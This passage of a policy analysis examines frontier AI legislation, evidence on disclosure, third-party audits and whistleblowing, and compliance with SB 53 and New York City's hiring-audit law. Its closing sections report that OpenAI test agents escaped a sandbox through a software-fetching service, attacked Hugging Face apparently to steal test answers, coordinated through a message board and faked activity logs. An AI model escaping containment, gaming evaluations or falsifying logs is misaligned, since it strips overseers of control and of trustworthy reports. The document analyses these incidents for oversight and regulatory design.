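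The draft makes the evidence from Illinois harder to interpret, because Anthropic supported a stricter bill there than the one that passed. A company may want audits but not want the government to choose the auditors. It may also ask for less from Congress because a federal law could preempt state laws, which an Illinois law could not do.

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors a single national standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group first targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

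Such spending can influence legislators who fear becoming the next target, even if it changes few votes. But no change in the drafts can be traced to it. The July bill became stricter on incident reporting and added emergency orders while Leading the Future was still active. Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that rich groups tend to face other rich groups partly applies here, although Anthropic's gift was much smaller than the money on the other side.

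### The midterms and the November revisions

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will set the agenda, since they will chair the committees and choose which text to start from. The result doesn't show that voters wanted stricter AI laws, because AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign.

The result has less effect on whose support a bill needs to become law. Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans already needed Democratic help in 2026. Democrats will need Republican help in 2027, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

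On November 19, about two weeks after the election, Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would make the federal rules a floor and add corrective orders. A floor would let California or Illinois keep or enact stricter laws, which removes Democrats' and safety groups' main objection since June. Corrective orders could help fill the gap in the July bill between an adequacy audit's recommendations and an emergency order. A separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still an outline in November, so it has no clauses to compare.

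The table shows what each proposal asks for and offers.

| Proposal | State laws overridden | What supporters of safety rules get |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| June draft | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | Frameworks, licensed audits, whistleblower protection |
| July bill | Three catastrophic-risk subjects, permanently | Faster incident reports, adequacy audits for the largest developers, emergency orders |
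| Senate talks | State AI laws, with no published limits | Duty of care, power to block releases |
| Anthropic's draft | Some state laws | Evaluations, court-ordered blocks |
| November revisions | None that are stricter than the federal rules | Corrective orders added to the July bill |

Until November, supporters of preemption had to offer more in exchange for it, accept a narrower version, or both. The November revisions nearly remove it. Companies would face a new federal law on top of the state laws, and Trump would lose the single national standard his executive order called for, so he has little reason to sign this version. It may be more useful to Democrats as an opening offer, since they could agree to a federal ceiling on state rules in 2027 in exchange for something else, such as a duty of care or an end date.

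Waiting carries risks for both sides. Republicans who want preemption will lose control of the committees in January. If Democrats who want a safety law can't reach a deal with Trump, they will have to wait until at least 2029 for a new president, though state laws will remain in force in the meantime. Bills not passed by January 3, 2027, expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

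### Is the FRONTIER Act an exception to dilution?

Six of the June draft's seven safety provisions survived into the July bill at least in part, and four survived intact or stronger. That gives a loose survival rate of 86 percent and a strict rate of 57 percent. The corresponding rates for SB 53 and RAISE were 57 percent and zero. Adding the emergency order in July and the corrective orders in November increases the contrast.

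The comparison favors the federal bill, though, because the June summary is much less detailed than the bill text and can hide changes in definitions, which is where the state bills lost much of their force. The state figures also cover changes through enactment, while the federal figures cover only seven weeks in which the sponsors revised their own draft. No committee had yet voted on the text, and the president had not threatened a veto to get changes.

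SB 1047 and SB 53 also grew stronger in committee, and both became weaker later. If a federal bill gains provisions before its first committee vote, that is equally consistent with the bill becoming weaker later and with it being a real exception.

State legislators could offer companies little except a milder version of the same duties, but Congress can also offer relief from state laws. That gives companies a reason to accept federal provisions they would otherwise fight, which could protect the stronger provisions as long as preemption stays in the bill. If sponsors insist on letting states set stricter rules, they may have to give up some of the duties that companies would have accepted in exchange for preemption.

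## Experiments and natural experiments on disclosure, audits and whistleblowing

Whether to give up a duty of care to get a safety law passed depends partly on what the remaining provisions achieve. The frontier AI laws are too new for their effects to be measured, but economists have studied disclosure, audits and whistleblowing in restaurants, mines, factories and hospitals. Some of these provisions worked well and others did little or nothing.

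### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, two months after a television report showed unsanitary restaurant kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Before the grades, hygiene had made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but afterward a restaurant with an A took in 5 percent more than one with a B. Hospitalizations for foodborne illness appeared to fall by 20 percent.

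This became one of the best-known successes of mandatory disclosure. According to *Fudging the Nudge*, a major survey of disclosure policies rated restaurant grading as one of only two "highly effective" systems. But the result for hospitalizations does not hold up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years earlier, so illness there was already falling. The basic method behind the original estimate is

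effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (comparison area after − comparison area before).

As an invented example, suppose hospitalizations per 100,000 people fell from 5 to 3.5 in Los Angeles and from 3.5 to 3 in the rest of California. Comparing the two drops would suggest that the grades prevented one hospitalization per 100,000 people. But if hospitalizations also fell by 1.5 in nearby counties that had the outbreak but no new grades, comparing Los Angeles with those counties would give an effect of zero. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, they found the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading.

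In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie defend comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state, but they find no significant difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the restaurant grades may have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho find this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019), because the region covers 55,000 square miles and illness fell just as fast throughout it.

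Nobody has overturned the findings on scores and revenue. However, Jin and Leslie had used the fall in hospitalizations to show that kitchens were cleaner, not that inspectors were more generous. Without that evidence, either could explain the higher scores.

Clearer evidence comes from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, where officials introduced restaurant grades in four areas in random order in 2017. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) found that the grades had no appreciable effect on illness, hospitalizations or food handling. The grades may have led customers to report more suspected food poisoning, but they may also have led inspectors to cite fewer serious violations for the same practices.

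The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider call mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that most people don't read disclosures, don't understand the ones they read, and don't use what they understand. According to Ho and colleagues, even they once treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a good example of simplification. If letter grades in restaurant windows did little for public health, a long safety framework on a company's website is unlikely to improve safety much by informing ordinary customers.

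Voluntary disclosure can also make missing information hard to interpret. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade and that the best A restaurants posted less often than weaker ones, so customers could not assume that a missing grade meant a dirty kitchen.

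### Disclosure to people who can act on it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website, so any effect came from putting them in front of investors. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by these companies with other mines. Safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by 0.9 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*.

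Investors seem to have caused the change. When a company reported an "imminent danger order" in an SEC filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company reported it to investors. Woody objects in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the rule leaves out mines whose owners are not registered with the SEC. The same limit would apply to AI developers without publicly traded shares, although their private investors might still react.

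Data breach laws instead work through individuals, by requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when states adopted these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. A person who gets such a notice can freeze their credit or watch their bank account, but someone who reads that a model might help terrorists build a biological weapon has no similar way to protect themselves.

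### The Gujarat experiment: who chooses the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. This gap suggests that many auditors were not taking all the required measurements.

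Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the old system. The others got a new one with four changes:

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Plants could look for a lenient auditor |
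| A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees | The usual price was too low to cover the tests |
| Another team repeated 20% of the readings, without warning | Auditors could invent readings |
| In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy | Careful auditors earned no more than careless ones |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants were above the legal limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot), but 59 percent were above it in repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from using better auditors.

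A simple inequality shows why the changes needed each other. An auditor who cares only about money will invent a reading if

*F* + *c* > *qL*,

where *F* is the future business or side payment from a satisfied client, *c* is the cost saved by skipping the work, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss that follows. Under the old system *F* was large and *q* was close to zero. Random assignment removes the hope of repeat business, but the auditor can still save money by staying home. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of travel and testing at about 26,000 rupees. If *F* is zero and a 20 percent chance of a repeat measurement is the only risk, honesty pays only when getting caught would cost the auditor more than

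26,000 / 0.2 = 130,000 rupees,

or nearly three audit fees. The experiment set no explicit penalty in its first year, but auditors may have expected to lose future work. Higher fees make that loss larger. Without the repeat measurements, however, auditors could keep the extra money and still invent readings.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. But auditors reported higher pollution as soon as the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped.

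Plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all of this came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because an accurate report could get them shut down. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when they were just above it.

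This is discouraging for audit laws that let a company choose its own auditor, as Illinois's law does and the FRONTIER Act would for compliance audits. Under Illinois's independence rules, an auditor still has an interest in being hired again. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards, but false reporting was still widespread. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

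A state could copy the experiment by assigning each developer an auditor, setting the fee, and having a second auditor repeat some of the checks. Learning how a frontier developer works takes time, so assignments might need to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits such as those of company accounts. The second auditor would need good records of the first one's work. Illinois makes such records harder to keep by letting developers stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes.

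Gujarat adopted only part of what the researchers had tested. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but needed a court's permission and did not start until 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a set fee. But as of 2019 the regulator had not introduced the repeat measurements, the part most likely to expose an auditor who invents readings. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but kept their existing rules.

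### Plans that companies write for themselves

The closest tested equivalent of a safety framework is probably a pollution-prevention plan. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to study their own processes and write plans to reduce toxic chemicals, but did not set targets or methods. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used data on about 31,000 plants and found that toxic releases fell by roughly 30 percent more at plants covered by the rules than at others, although the effect faded after about six years.

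This is encouraging for safety frameworks, since a company can learn something useful by writing a plan even if nobody evaluates it. But there are two reasons to expect less from AI developers. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money, whereas delaying a model to test it usually costs money. A separate federal law also required the factories to report their toxic releases every year, so outsiders could compare the plans with the results, but no similar measure exists for catastrophic AI risk.

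### Whistleblowers and rewards

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of these cases and the SEC about 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

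Financial rewards seem to help expose fraud. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue companies that defraud the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. In health care, where such suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Leder-Luis later estimated in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud.

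California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation but offers them no reward. Adding a reward would be harder than in health care because a safety violation may not involve any money to recover. If a whistleblower received 30 percent of the penalty, the law's $1 million cap on penalties would limit the reward to $300,000 per violation. Some employees at leading AI companies could lose far more than that in shares and future pay.

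### Incident reports

Incident reporting in aviation lets airlines learn from each other's near misses. In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

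The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft, training and radar all contributed, so it is hard to say how much the reports helped.

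Voluntary reporting systems can miss most of the harm they are meant to record. Classen and colleagues (2011), in the journal *Health Affairs*, compared ways of detecting harm from medical care at three American hospitals. In a sample of 795 patient records, a detailed review found 354 cases of harm, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded only 4. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that a hospital is very safe or that its staff rarely report harm.

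The same ambiguity will affect AI incident reports. If a developer reports no incidents for a year, a state agency cannot tell whether none occurred or the developer missed some. Fines for failing to report encourage companies to report what they find, but can also discourage them from looking. An auditor who compares a developer's internal logs with its reports could help with both problems.

### What liability adds

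The evidence on liability is mixed, even in medicine, where researchers have studied it most. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that preventable harm in hospitals rose in five states, compared with other states, after they capped some malpractice damages in the mid-2000s. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that prevents active-duty service members from suing over care at military hospitals, although their families can sue. Hospital care cost about 5 percent less for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health.

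These studies concern common injuries. Liability probably deters catastrophes less, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Dropping private suits from an AI bill loses only the extra deterrence they would add, since ordinary injury law stays in place. Depending on its wording, a duty of care could let an attorney general act against careless conduct before anyone is hurt, which injury suits do not allow. None of the studies above measures the value of that power.

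### Features of the provisions that worked

The table lists the design features that seem to separate useful provisions from empty ones, and compares them with the state frontier laws.

| Feature | Evidence | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| The information reaches someone who can act on it | Mine safety improved once investors saw the records | Anyone can read the frameworks, but few readers can act on them |
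| The reported measure reflects actual harm | Restaurant grades did not reduce illness in King County | Frameworks describe procedures, not results |
| Someone independent checks the information | False pollution readings fell by 80% in Gujarat | Only Illinois requires audits, and the developer chooses the auditor |
| Bad results have serious consequences | The plants most at risk of closure cleaned up | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
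| People who report honestly do not suffer for it | Pilots avoid penalties, and rewards encourage employees to expose fraud | California and Illinois protect some employees, but neither pays rewards |

A provision with only one of these features may achieve little. Accurate audits had little effect on Gujarat's cleaner plants, which rarely faced severe penalties. According to a project summary on Grantome, more frequent government inspections in Gujarat improved compliance only modestly and at considerable cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

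### Do these results apply to rare catastrophes?

All of these studies counted something, such as injuries, pollution or fraud. Nobody can evaluate an AI safety law this way if the disaster it aims to prevent has never happened. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a law cuts it to 0.5 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then

0.99¹⁰ = 90 percent without the law, and

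0.995¹⁰ = 95 percent with it.

Even if the law halved the annual risk, ten years without an incident would be almost as likely without the law as with it, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as security breaches or skipped tests. Such substitutes can be misleading. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, by Elias and Ho, describes mixed evidence on whether restaurant inspection scores correlate with outbreaks of illness. Companies may also work toward the measure instead of the goal, as Leslie thought health insurers might do to get a better grade on their report cards (Stanford GSB, 2005).

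The small number of people who can judge a safety framework is less of a problem. In Gujarat, the audit reports had to reach only one reader, a regulator that could close a plant. The mining disclosures depended on investors who could sell their shares. An AI safety framework could work the same way if a few experts read it closely and at least one of them had the power to respond. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is the closest equivalent to cutting off a factory's electricity.

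The Gujarat experiment is better evidence for compliance audits than for adequacy audits. A second auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, much as a second team can remeasure a smokestack. But two honest experts can disagree about whether those tests were good enough, which makes it much harder to reward auditors for accuracy.

Companies may also underestimate a disaster they have never seen. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that in the second year after a mining disaster, other mines in the same state had accident rates 18 to 80 percent lower and productivity 11 percent lower. The lost output was worth about two and a half times the estimated value of the safety gains, so some of the response may have been excessive, but it came only after deaths nearby.

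Incident reporting can let people learn from near misses before anyone dies, as the United crew's report could have helped the TWA pilots. For this to work in AI, the legal definition of an incident has to include events that caused no harm, and California's definition covers only some of these.

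## Compliance with AI laws already in force

It is easier to observe whether companies obey a law than whether the law makes anyone safer, and a few AI laws have been in force long enough to have a compliance record. The oldest of these covers hiring software, but it is relevant here because it requires the kind of outside audit that California and New York cut from their frontier AI bills.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

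New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

Lawmakers and then city officials narrowed the audit requirement before it took effect. The bill introduced in 2020 would have barred companies from selling unaudited tools and required audits to test compliance with employment discrimination law in general. The enacted law put the duty on employers and limited the audit to race, ethnicity and sex. Under the rules city officials then wrote, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.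 For example, if a recruiter uses software scores to help cut 1,000 applicants to 20 but gives them the same weight as work experience, her company needs no audit.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, and that only nineteen audits appeared in its first six months. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found posted audits from 18. That looks like mass disobedience, but an employer with no posted audit may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. If *u* is the share of the 391 employers that used a covered tool, then

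compliance rate = 18 / (391 × *u*).

Compliance was 92 percent if 5 percent of the employers used a covered tool, but only 9 percent if half did. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, so a missing audit could mean either that an employer complied or that it broke the law. A simple fix would be to require every large employer to file a statement saying whether it uses a covered tool, since a false statement is easier to punish than silence.

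The city's enforcement agency had much the same difficulty as the researchers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants could not help much either, because they often didn't know that a tool had screened them. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also criticizes the agency's limited efforts to look for violations itself, and reports that the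 agency promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

Even a posted audit can mean little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability among the law's problems. The law also does not require an employer to act if an audit finds a large gap between groups, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

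### Safety frameworks in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, leaves companies less room to decide that they are exempt, because its coverage depends on computing power and revenue. But companies write their own safety frameworks, so they have discretion over what the law requires of them.

The leading developers have published such documents. Anthropic released one in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 29, 2026. AESOP Academy (2026) describes it as a single document meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI promises to place every new model in one of three tiers and apply that tier's safeguards. The company also still uses its older Preparedness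 Framework.

A company's broken promise is easiest to detect when the promise is specific. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet law, but it now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the same conduct today could be a violation. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise against including numerical thresholds in a framework.

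The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and led to a dispute over vague wording. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if such a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for it.

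The law bans false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). An ambiguous framework makes a violation harder to prove and a good-faith defense easier to make.

The Midas Project's September complaint is stronger because it is easy to check. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview in June and in full in July, then GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing the tiers its new framework called for (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control,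 the danger behind that summer's incidents.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, there would be 3 × 4 = 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million. Either fine would matter much less to OpenAI than the embarrassment. For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as a large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, the fines would be 0.6 and 2.4 percent of revenue.

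Nearly a year after the law took effect, it is still unclear what it requires in practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) writes that California has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Requiring more detail would help outsiders find violations, but the law does not clearly give any state agency the power to do so.

### Filings and complaints that outsiders cannot see

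The summaries of in-house risks that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services are confidential. Individual incident reports are also confidential, and the state's first annual summary of them, with company names removed, is not due until 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The public can therefore check whether a company has a framework but can't yet count the incidents it has reported.

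Legislators were not much better informed. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Her remark is evidence of poor oversight rather than of widespread violations, since the companies may be filing everything they should.

No employee appears to have publicly used the law's whistleblower protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one amendment removed contractors, so the law does not protect an outside specialist hired to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The law does let employees who win a retaliation case recover their lawyers' fees,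 the kind of clause that made American job discrimination law usable. Employees may be using internal channels that leave no public trace, so the lack of public cases is as hard to interpret as the missing audits in New York City.

### The European Code's influence in California

The EU's AI Office could already ask developers for information, and on August 2, 2026, it gained the power to fine them. The four months since then are little time for an investigation to end in a fine, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Signatories of the Code of Practice send their full frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the office, so outsiders have little evidence of how well they comply.

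The Code's one visible effect so far is in California. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four risk areas that the Code requires signatories to assess. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers three of them: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. SB 53 does not list the fourth, manipulation, and it leaves any risk tiers up to the company. But it requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so California's attorney general may now be able to enforce OpenAI's European commitments on manipulation.

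New York's RAISE Act has no compliance record yet, because its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

### Better documents and lower risk

No study seems to have scored the same companies' frameworks or model reports before and after these duties began. The closest substitute is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine AI companies twice a year. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a recent edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

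One possible explanation is that companies make weaker promises once those promises are legally enforceable. Another is competition, which would weaken promises even without a law. To distinguish the two, a researcher could score several years of documents from developers covered by these laws and from similar developers that are not, then check whether the gap in scores changed in January 2026. There may be too few frontier developers for a clear answer.

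Even a large improvement in scores would show only that the documents had improved. OpenAI had unusually detailed documents in the summer of 2026, when it repeatedly lost control of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). It might have had more incidents without its frameworks, but neither the documents nor the incidents show whether it would have.

### Which of the 2026 incidents had to be reported?

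In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was through a service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

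According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. Around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left notes for each other, and about 700 joined the attack.

California officials say the state did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Because negotiators narrowed the definition in 2025, OpenAI did not have to report one of the most serious AI incidents yet disclosed.

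Snow's reading is open to challenge because the attack may instead fall under the law's category for models that deceive their developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The category excludes deception in tests designed to produce it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so a court might well decide that the exclusion doesn't apply. Even so, a company has little reason to send a report when the agency that receives such reports says none was due.

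The table applies California's law and the EU Code to the incidents. Entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are judgments based on their texts, not official rulings.

| Incident | California | EU Code | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Hugging Face disclosed a breach, and OpenAI later said its models were responsible |
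| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | No | Unclear; depends on the harm | Reuters investigation |
| OpenAI model escapes a sandbox and posts on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Probably not | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Meta systems enter other organizations' networks | No | Unclear for Anthropic; Meta has not signed | The companies |
| OpenAI loses control of agents over 80 times in testing | Unclear; few details are public | Unclear | The attorney general's investigation |

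The New York and Illinois laws would probably give the same answers as California's, since they follow the same template.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, as its sponsor Scott Wiener told Mission Local. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

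However, a broader definition might not have revealed this attack much sooner. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, days before OpenAI connected it to its own test and could have reported it. The May hijacking better supports a broader reporting duty, because it did not become public until about September. If OpenAI knew of it at the time, a report that month would have alerted officials roughly two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

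It is still unclear what OpenAI knew in May. In August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a review based on access OpenAI gave them voluntarily. The company limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated the problem. A voluntary review can reveal a great deal, but only about what the company lets researchers study. A compliance audit like the one Illinois will require should address some of the questions this review left open.

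OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A group of 15 states also demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

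On November 16, Bonta sued. The title page of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. He did not build the case around SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which the title page does not cite. A breach of another statute can still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because it bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair ones.

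The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but they resemble what an attorney general would have had to prove under the duty of care in SB 1047. If the court accepts them, general California law may already provide some of the protection that legislators gave up with that provision, but if it rejects them, the loss of the provision will look more serious.

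The investigation was also a slow way to get information. Bonta says OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did admit to losing control of its agents over 80 times. That number is alarming, but we can't turn it into a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. Another developer with a lower number might have safer models, run fewer tests or do less monitoring. A reporting duty with a standard definition of loss of control would make it easier to compare developers.

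Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). It would take 400 such violations to match SB 53's maximum for one. The total therefore depends on how the court counts. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack were a separate violation, the maximum would be

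17,600 × $2,500 = $44 million

per defendant. If the whole attack were one violation, it would be $2,500. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, which Bonta also wants (Holtzclaw, 2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*), could easily matter more than either sum.

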